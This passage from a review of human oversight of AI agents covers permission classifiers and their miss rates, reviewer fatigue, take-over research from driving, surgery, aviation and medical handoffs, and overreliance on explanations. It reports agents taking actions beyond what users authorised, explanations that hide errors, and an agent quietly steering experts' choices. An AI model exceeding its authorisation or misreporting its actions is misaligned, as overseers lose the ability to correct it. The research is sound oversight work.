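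Ji and colleagues give a reason for caution about relying on software alone to catch dangerous commands, even if it catches most of them and people miss most of them. In April 2026, they published AmPermBench, a test made of 128 requests whose limits are easy to get wrong. One asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a shared computing cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. Others involve deleting old code branches, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests range from exact commands to hints, such as saying that a job "could use attention".

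Auto mode guarded the agent throughout, and no people took part. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0 percent).

Auto mode missed unauthorised actions for two reasons. First, it allowed edits to files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that users can review and reverse them. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the list of jobs instead, and these unchecked edits accounted for 51 of the misses. Second, the classifier examined the other 91 unauthorised actions but missed 64 of them (70.3 percent). It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it examined (31.9 percent).

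These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 89 percent. The testers' prompts contained clearly dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They warn against comparing their rates with those from ordinary use. They also tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project it protects. Another AI model graded the actions, and its grades matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

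The classifier made mistakes about what the user meant, which the user could quickly clear up if the prompt read "Cancels 3 jobs, 2 not yours". This suggests letting software handle the plainly dangerous commands and asking people what they intended. This is a guess, because no one has measured how well people would judge the ambiguous requests, and after 50 prompts they might approve those too.

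The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. A person reading a narrative explanation lacks this protection because they read the justification first.

### Reviewers who comment less

People who check agents' code after it is finished seem to shift in the same direction as the testers, but over months instead of minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

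The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents improved, and all of the main ones were updated during the seven months. Yu and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. Approval of human-written code in the same projects also fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues also consider it important that the reviewers whose approvals rose most were those whose comments fell most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it would need fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean only that code sat in a longer queue. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't establish that any reviewer missed a fault they would once have caught.

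### More output than anyone can read

Attention would be short even if nobody ever got tired. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They estimated how long it would take staff to read everything their agents wrote, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the weekly figures from their chart:

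| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

The engineering figure is more than twice the 168 hours in a week. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, it corresponds to more than 6 million words, and code takes longer to read than prose. An engineer with four hours a week to spare could read about 1 percent of it. Anthropic's staff use agents far more than most people do, but at least for this group, it is more useful to choose which 1 percent an overseer should see than to shorten the whole by half, which would still leave far more than they could read.

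The shortage also gives employees a reason to answer approval requests quickly when they know that several agents are idle until they respond. In the same study, agents spent 80 percent of elapsed session time waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent of the total, so some of the time that agents save is spent managing them.

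One engineer in the study complained that agents ask for attention like children who find an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger equally urgent. Hochstein connects this to an older argument by Klein and others that automation can't be a good team member without some idea of what the people around it are doing. As a modest first step, each request could state what happens if the person doesn't answer for an hour. Messages such as "Nothing runs until you reply" and "The sale price ends at 3" would let someone with ten waiting agents decide which one to check first.

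### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more than tiredness, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the system fails. A programmer who lets agents write everything may slowly lose the skill needed to spot a bad change.

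Users' approvals can also shape how agents behave, an effect Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers often treat approvals as a sign of success and may train or tune agents on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this rewards agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which in turn make people less careful. This could happen without any developer intending it.

This is a position paper, and the loop is a prediction. Some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and none of it follows overseers of agents long enough to show their skills declining. Programming skill was important in the experiment with hidden defects, which is at least consistent with the argument.

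Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. They agree in part with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argue that reading an explanation takes the same attention that overseeing wears down, and that no display can fix a schedule that leaves someone approving actions all day. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports their point about fatigue, though the low starting rate suggests that the prompt may matter as well.

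Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The person records their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the person reviews related actions as a batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation tracks whether review time falls while approvals stay constant |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI |
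| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long runs |
| Role design | The overseer gains nothing from approving and has no output target |

Many of these measures assume an employer. Someone using a coding agent at home has no one to share a shift with, and because they are both user and overseer, they always gain from a quick approval. Batching reduces interruptions, but a person who reviews ten actions after they have run can only repair the damage, so it suits reversible actions best. Friction slows every safe action as well as the rare dangerous one, and people tend to dislike systems that impose it. Monitoring can easily turn into surveillance of employees, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people who know someone is timing them can leave a prompt open without reading it.

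They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, and giving the overseer a break or more training after a miss. Anthropic's experiment did this once with each of 1,053 people. Doing it regularly would also increase the share of actions worth refusing. If 5 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous and an organisation adds 20 harmless fakes, the overseer meets something worth refusing five times as often, and finds out immediately whether they were right. The fakes could also settle the question Anthropic's study left open, if half the overseers saw the raw command and half saw its effects.

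## When to explain, and how to hand over control

An overseer who no longer reads permission prompts closely may still read a message that comes before the agent starts work or after it has stopped. A designer can explain something at four moments, and the overseer has a different amount of time at each:

| Moment | Time to read | What fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Minutes | The agent's limits, and when it will stop | "If Friday is sold out, I'll stop and ask." |
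| Just before an action | Seconds, or longer if the agent waits | The action and one reason | "Friday is sold out. Choosing Saturday." |
| At the alert | 1 or 2 seconds | One cue | "Wrong day" |
| After control has passed | Minutes, if the agent has stopped | The current state, what remains to do, what went wrong | "Two Saturday tickets in the basket. Nothing paid." |

The best measurements come from automated driving. In a car with conditional automation (Level 3 on the industry's scale), the driver may look away from the road until the car meets something it can't handle. The car then issues a take-over request, and the driver has a few seconds to resume control. Unless noted otherwise, participants in the driving studies below responded in real time in a simulator, and no language-model agent was involved. These studies also differ from most agent runs because the car alerts the driver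 when it needs help, whereas an agent that has misread a request usually carries on.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that measured the time from a request or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. Averages in single experiments ran from 0.69 seconds to 19.79, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within the same experiment show what made drivers faster or slower:

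| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The last two rows each rest on five or fewer studies. Requests that pointed towards the hazard did not make drivers any faster.

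Drivers with more time used it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow take-over may be a careful one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) likewise warns that faster take-overs are not necessarily safer, and that researchers also need to measure how hard drivers brake and how close they come to other cars.

The average of 2.72 seconds probably understates how long take-overs would take on the road, because it leaves out people who never responded and many participants had several attempts. It also covers only the time until the driver first uses the controls. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that drivers need another 25 to 30 seconds to regain stable control. Similarly, an overseer can pause an agent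 in a second and then need several minutes to sort out a half-finished booking.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much notice drivers need. It divides the notice into the take-over time and a buffer for doing the manoeuvre well. In the studies that recommended an amount, the take-over time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds, or almost 9 seconds in all. Extra notice stops helping after a while, and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. By this standard, the 8 seconds in the delivery address example would be slightly short even for a driver, who can see a blocked lane at a glance instead of having to read a form.

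### Before the task

An explanation given in advance takes no time away from the intervention, but people have to remember it. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who had learned the system's limits took over faster and more successfully the first time, though the benefit faded after a few take-overs. In another experiment, user manuals didn't appear to help drivers judge whether they needed to take over.

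Practice may work better than reading. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new kinds of request that might save a fraction of a second. An agent product could ask each new user to pause a harmless run once. A user who typed "stop" would then learn, with nothing at stake, that the message only joins a queue.

The plan is another good place for an early explanation, since users reject plans far more often than single permission requests. The plan can include what the agent will do if it meets an obstacle that the designer or user can foresee, such as a sold-out train. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends such prepared routines for teams of people and agents under time pressure. Its guidelines come from earlier research and expert workshops,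 and the paper did not test them in an experiment.

### Just before an action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, compared explanations given before and after an action. Each of 32 people took four trips in a simulated car that did all the driving. On one trip the car explained its unexpected actions 7 seconds in advance, and on another within a second afterwards. On a third it explained what it was about to do and asked for permission, and on the fourth it explained nothing.

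Participants trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. Explaining afterward had no clear advantage over silence. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either, and participants considered the car less intelligent when it asked than when it explained itself and went ahead.

These results concern attitudes, because nobody took over and the car always acted reasonably. Each version of the car also encountered different events, which may explain some of the difference. A message that raises trust would be harmful if the agent were about to do something wrong. The 7-second interval is still a useful guide to message length. An overseer could read 29 words in that time, or read 10 and have more than 4 seconds left to decide and act.

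It is less clear what those words should describe. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked by itself in an emergency. About a second before it braked, some students heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing. The students were driving throughout, so they were doing a live task but did not have to take over from the car.

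Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.8 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so 1.1 times on average, but felt the most negative. Students who heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", felt the most positive, but drove no better than students who heard nothing.

Koo and colleagues used six measures of safe driving, and only this one differed significantly. If the six were unrelated and the messages had no effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6 percent. The drivers could also feel the car brake, which made "Car is braking" redundant. An overseer can't feel an agent delete a file, so telling them what the agent is doing may be more useful than it was in the car. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation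 with two experiments on public roads, also found that advance alerts helped, but that drivers couldn't process several messages at once.

When a car can predict well ahead that it will need the driver, it can make the request in stages. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 people left a simulated motorway after either a single request or one in three stages: information, a warning and a command. With the staged request, they looked at the road sooner, took over faster and were better prepared. The people who waited for the command before responding were among those who benefited most. An agent could use stages for an expected payment, but each stage is another interruption, and a person with ten agents would soon stop reading the first two messages.

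A continuous display is an alternative. According to *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), drivers who could see what the car had detected switched off the automation less often and took over just as quickly when they had to. For agents, this might mean fewer false stops, provided the interventions the display prevented were unnecessary.

### At the alert

Even a small amount of meaning in an alert takes time to process. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested three alerts with 40 people who had to steer around roadworks. The alerts were a plain red circle, an arrow showing which way to go, and a picture of a car coming up from behind. Each came as an image, a vibration pattern in the seat, or both.

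| Alert | First reaction, all versions | Strongest acceleration, image and vibration together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain circle | 1.45 seconds | 9.1 m/s² |
| Arrow | 1.61 seconds | 8.1 m/s² |
| Picture of the danger | 1.58 seconds | 7.6 m/s² |

The picture slowed people's first reaction by about an eighth of a second, but the average time they took to begin steering didn't differ significantly between the three alerts. When combined with vibration, the picture also made their manoeuvres 16 percent gentler than the plain circle did, perhaps because they knew where the other car was before they swerved. Every alert was valid, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong arrow would have affected people's responses.

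*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a study of 64 people, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Drivers who got explanations before, during and after the take-over were not significantly faster, but their steering angle varied 58 percent less. Because they got all three explanations, nobody can tell which helped.

Researchers have studied wording less. Matsuo and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright (not the Wright who studied convoys) that compared three spoken alerts for young drivers. Drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after "take over control" or "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". The last alert also told drivers what to do with the cue, but apparently they did better when they worked that out themselves.

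A longer message may take up mental capacity the driver needs for the manoeuvre. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that situation awareness mainly sped up reflexive responses, while spare mental capacity had more effect on the quality of the take-over. The best content also depends on the driver and the problem. *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design on Driver Takeover* (Xie and Yuan) recommends different information for experienced and inexperienced drivers. In preliminary results from *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues), the benefit of explanations appeared to vary with the kind of attack on the car.

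### After control has passed

Matsuo and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to live oversight of an agent, because the car gave no alert at the crucial moment. The simulated car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or visibility under 40 metres, and all 45 participants read about these and other limits in a manual. Ten seconds before reaching a limit, the car told the driver to take over. One group heard only "Take over!", while a second also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!" The third group heard the cause and, after dealing with the problem and switching the automation back on, a 10-second explanation of the limit.

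After 13 stretches of road, the car approached a sharp curve and the request failed:

| What drivers had heard earlier | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Request and cause | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request, cause and later explanation | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The later explanation did not reduce the time drivers had for any take-over, and they seem to have learned from it to treat a tight curve as a cue. The manual contained the same facts, but almost half of the drivers who had only the manual and a request with no explanation crashed. Workload ratings did not differ between the groups.

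With 15 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The participants also had nothing else to do while the car drove, and the failure involved a limit they had just rehearsed several times. An agent's limits are rarely as definite as a curve radius. Still, an explanation such as "I can't see fees that appear only after login" could help a user step in the next time the agent gives no warning. Whether users learn from it needs testing. In an earlier study that Matsuo and colleagues cite, explanations given 14 seconds after a request made drivers feel they understood the system better, but the researchers did not check whether their understanding had improved.

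### When surgeons take over from trainees

A senior surgeon supervising a trainee gets no take-over request either, and has to decide during the operation when to step in. *Operating From the Other Side of the Table* (Moulton et al., 2010) describes how control passes back and forth as the surgeon tries to protect the patient and still let the trainee learn.

*Entrustment of General Surgery Residents in the Operating Room* (Teman et al., 2014) reports how teaching surgeons said they decide how much independence to give a trainee. Two important considerations were the skill they had seen the trainee show and their own confidence with the operation. Their own confidence makes sense as a consideration because a surgeon who knows how to repair a mistake can wait longer before stepping in. By the same reasoning, an overseer who doesn't know how to restore a deleted folder should stop an agent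 earlier than one who does.

Surgeons can also step in without taking the instruments. DaRosa and colleagues (2013), in *A Theory-Based Model for Teaching and Assessing Residents in the Operating Room*, set out a scale of four roles, and each has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Role | What the surgeon does | Equivalent with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision only | Watches for safety, offers no unrequested advice | The agent runs while the overseer watches |
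| Passive help | Assists and follows the trainee's lead | The overseer answers the agent's questions |
| Active help | Leads the trainee through the key steps | The agent asks before each action |
| Show and tell | Performs the key steps and explains them | The overseer takes over |

An overseer who feels uneasy could move one row down the table instead of choosing between stopping the agent and leaving it alone. Applying the scale to AI agents is an analogy, since DaRosa and colleagues designed it for teaching and did not test which role prevents the most errors.

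Surgeons are also a poor guide to exactly when to intervene. They hold back partly because trainees need the practice, but letting an agent finish a doubtful step usually teaches it nothing. A surgeon can take over the operation, whereas many people use agents for work they couldn't do themselves. These users can pause the agent safely but may make things worse by taking over.

### Getting a captain to listen

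In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors and should challenge any mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31 of the 37 accidents it examined (84 percent), along with many plan continuation errors. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, so the pilot who should have objected was usually the junior one.

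The 84 percent shows that having a second trained person in the cockpit, with the same instruments and every reason to pay attention, often wasn't enough. It doesn't measure how often monitoring fails in general because, as with plan continuation errors, accident reports leave out the flights that ended well.

In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu describe how they studied what pilots say when they do object. They gave pilots written incidents, such as a flight heading towards a storm, and asked what they would say to the other pilot. Captains tended to give commands ("Turn 30 degrees right"). First officers were more likely to hint ("That return at 25 miles looks mean"), which leaves the captain to work out that the first officer wants to turn.

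The researchers asked pilots to rate how effective different wordings would be. Captains and first officers both rated bare commands lower than requests that appealed to a shared responsibility, such as "We need to deviate right about now." They also rated a request higher when it included the problem or goal behind it. But the pilots were rating sentences on paper, and no captain had to change course. Commands are also unwelcome partly because of the relationship between two colleagues, which matters less when the warning comes from software.

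The need for a reason probably does carry over. A busy overseer can easily ignore a hint such as "This folder looks large". With "Pause now" followed by the reason, they know what is being asked of them and what problem to check.

Airline pilots are also widely taught that if the other pilot doesn't respond properly to two challenges, they should assume that pilot can't respond and take control. Software could use a milder version of this rule and pause the agent if an overseer ignores two warnings about a deletion.

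### Handing over a patient

Once an agent has stopped, the overseer is like a doctor starting a shift, who takes on patients in the middle of their treatment. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a structured way to hand over patients between junior doctors on children's wards in nine North American hospitals. Its name, I-PASS, lists the parts in order:

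1. *Illness severity* is how sick the patient is, and how closely the doctor needs to watch.
2. *Patient summary* covers what brought the patient in and what has happened since.
3. *Action list* is what remains to be done, by when.
4. *Situation awareness and contingency plans* cover what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
5. *Synthesis by receiver* means that the doctor taking over repeats the main points and asks questions.

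The researchers counted errors in 10,740 admissions before and after the hospitals introduced the programme:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harmful events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harmful events nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Harm that a better handover could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after, so the structure improved them without making them longer.

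Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but there was no comparison group working the old way at the same time, so other changes may have contributed. The programme also included workshops, role play, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to change habits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the five parts and how much from the training, or whether any one part mattered more than the others.

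### A handover message for a computer-use agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to shorten a hotel stay from three nights to two if the change is free. The website doesn't allow changes, so the agent books a new room for two nights and then goes to cancel the old one. The cancellation page shows a fee of £90. The program around the agent plays a sound, pauses the run and shows the first line below. The rest appears underneath:

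| Part | Message | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Paused before cancelling your old room. Fee is £90, expected £0. | Driving experiments |
| Urgency | Nothing runs until you reply. Free cancellation of the new room ends at 18:00. | I-PASS |
| State | You now hold two bookings: the old one for 3 nights, the new one for 2. | I-PASS |
| To do | Cancel one booking. | I-PASS |
| If you wait | After 18:00, cancelling the new room costs £160. | I-PASS |
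| Not checked | Whether the hotel would waive the fee. | No direct test |
| Confirm | Which booking should I keep? I'll repeat your choice before cancelling. | I-PASS |

The alert has 11 words and takes less than 3 seconds to read. The remaining 59 words take about 14 seconds, which would be too long during a live run but is acceptable once the agent has stopped. Unlike the firefighters' briefing, this message puts what the overseer has to deal with before any account of what the agent intended.

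The driving research supports using a sound, keeping the first line short and naming the cause. Naming the cause may help people respond better, but the research gives little reason to expect them to respond faster. The evidence for the middle of the message comes from I-PASS, which was tested only as part of a whole programme, with trained doctors who could question each other. Pausing first goes beyond the driving research, because most agents can stop between actions, whereas a car can't safely stop dead in its lane. No one has tested this message, or any of its parts, with people overseeing a computer-use agent.

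The state line needs the most care because an overseer may rely entirely on the screen, while a doctor starting a shift can go and look at the patient. The program should therefore take that line from the hotel's own booking pages and link to them.

The message leaves out why the agent booked the new room before checking the fee, which the user doesn't need to know to choose a booking. That explanation could appear when the user restarts the agent, as the explanations did in Matsuo and colleagues' experiment. The user might then want to add a rule, such as "Check fees before booking anything".

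The agent also has to take back control safely. The user might phone the hotel, get the fee waived, cancel the old room and press Resume. If the agent relies on its last screenshot, which still shows two bookings, it could cancel the remaining one. Before acting, it should reload the bookings page and report what it finds: "One booking left, 2 nights. Nothing more to cancel."

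## Explanations that make a wrong action look right

An agent that resumes a hotel booking might report "One booking left, 2 nights" after reading an out-of-date page. The message looks the same as a true one, and a user who wants to be finished will probably accept it. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an agent's wrong action or answer, and they usually measure it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. Someone who accepts 8 of an AI system's 10 wrong answers has an overreliance rate of 80 percent, regardless of how they handled the right ones.

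In many experiments, explanations either did not change or increased how often people accepted an AI agent's wrong actions. Designers had hoped that explanations would make this happen less often, because a person who reads a bad reason ought to become suspicious.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people do tasks from three datasets with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. The system only gave advice, so the setting most resembles a person approving an agent's action before it happens.

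Earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those experiments the AI system alone did better than either the person alone or the person and system together. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and a person 75 percent, even a meaningless explanation will raise the person's score if it persuades them to agree with the system more often. Bansal and colleagues used a system about as accurate as the people, so that explanations could improve decisions only by helping people tell right advice from wrong.

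The same problem can hide harm when bad actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them bad, and an explanation makes the overseer 5 percentage points more likely to accept any action:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions approved (of 980) | 882 | 931 |
| Bad actions approved (of 20) | 10 | 11 |
| Correct decisions | 892 | 940 |

In this invented example, the explanation raises the overseer's accuracy from 89 to 94 percent, but one more bad action gets through. That is an improvement only if one bad action does less harm than 49 false stops. A company that tracked only accuracy would adopt the explanation without comparing the two harms.

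A theory of overreliance also has to account for mixed results from other experiments. Giving a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds in the simulated convoy, but a one-sentence reason made people somewhat more likely to adopt the computer's choice in the Mars landing task.

### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. They can do the task themselves, use the explanation to verify the answer, or accept the answer with no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than redoing the work. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't make checking much easier. For instance, when the task was to answer a question about a passage, reading the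 explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Like Bansal and colleagues' participants, they were judging advice rather than an agent's actions.

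In the first study, with 340 people, the line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no notable difference in small or medium ones. Finding a route through a maze that large is much harder than checking whether a line hits a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change their behaviour.

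In the later studies, explanations that took less effort to use reduced overreliance more. One of the harder ones listed the path's turns in words ("left, up, right"), which a participant had to trace on the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more.

These results support showing an overseer something quick to compare, such as the requested folder beside the affected one. But when the simulated AI's suggestion was wrong, its explanation always contained a visible mistake, and an agent's explanation may not. An agent that writes "Updated an outdated test" after breaking the refund rule gives the reader no such mistake to notice. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer, and that many tasks don't allow this however good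 the explanation is.

A rough sum shows how much time a check deserves:

*value of a check = chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × time lost if the error gets through*

If an action has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a check finds half of such errors, and an error takes 60 minutes to repair, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. If the check takes longer than that, skipping it is sensible, even though some wrong actions will get through.

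The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Chance of an error | Chance that the check finds it | Loss | Worth of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 60 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 2% | 90% | 60 minutes | 65 seconds |
| 2% | 50% | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 0.2% | 50% | 60 minutes | under 4 seconds |

A good explanation makes the check shorter or more likely to find the error. "Deletes 2,310 files, expected 40" does both. A bad explanation only changes how likely the person thinks an error is. If "Updated an outdated test" persuades an overseer that the chance of an error is 0.2 percent when it is really 2 percent, a check worth spending 36 seconds on will seem worth less than 4. This could explain why a careful person stops checking after reading a fluent explanation.

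People also consider only the losses they expect to bear themselves. Anthropic's testers had little to gain from reading the permission prompts because none of their own code was at risk. In ordinary work, the damage may fall on a customer or a colleague, so the person doing a check can have reason to spend only seconds on it even when the company would benefit from their spending minutes.

For live intervention, the check also has to fit the time available. An overseer with 8 seconds left can't finish a 36-second check, however valuable, unless they pause the agent first.

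### Making people decide first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to design an interface so that people have to think before they can rely on its advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. Participants were again judging advice, not stopping an agent.

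Despite this improvement, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people in this experiment also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. Like the people supervising the convoy, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs most helped participants with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they tend to enjoy mental effort. Those least inclined to check an agent's work might therefore benefit least from an interface designed to make them check it.

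Cognitive forcing, such as having people decide before they see an AI's recommendation, also takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared this approach with showing the recommendation at the start. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation at the start were significantly faster and, in at least some conditions, just as accurate. Time pressure also slightly increased overreliance among people who decided first, though this may depend on how rushed they were at each stage. So when people are rushed, having them decide first may slow them down without making them more careful.

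A designer could avoid this problem by having the user estimate the right result before the run. When a user asks an agent to delete old test results, the program could show the question "About how many files should this remove?" The user's answer, perhaps 40, would then appear beside the number in the command. The user would make the estimate while there was time to think, and would only have to compare two numbers when the command came up. Researchers have not tested this with agents, and users who have no idea how many files there are would probably enter an arbitrary number.

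### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An agent can sway people without getting anything wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial with 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tests whether one thing caused another. Anthropic announced the results on 27 October 2026 in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*.

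Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, studying data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent but hadn't defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices the analysts faced along the way:

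| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

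Each choice was between two defensible options, but it could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unaltered, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option. The analysts made these choices during the work and could overrule the agent, so the setting most resembles approving an action before the agent takes it.

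The analysts went with the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Many probably had no view of their own at first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 percent of decisions. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

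Analysts who had already chosen a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other side, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When they had to justify those choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52 percent) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick also reports that nobody guessed the agent's position had been set in advance, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

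The 85 percent may not have been hiding anything or fooling themselves, since an analyst can reasonably explain why yield per hectare is a good measure without saying who thought of the argument. But an employer who reads that justification can't tell whether the analyst weighed both options or copied the agent's case for one. A product that asked overseers to type a reason before approving an action would have the same problem.

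Older evidence suggests that professionals underestimate such influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing asking prices the researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but most of the agents, unlike the students, didn't admit it. It also describes a study of 50 people who read mammograms for a living, in which the 6 most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

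#### Deference and error

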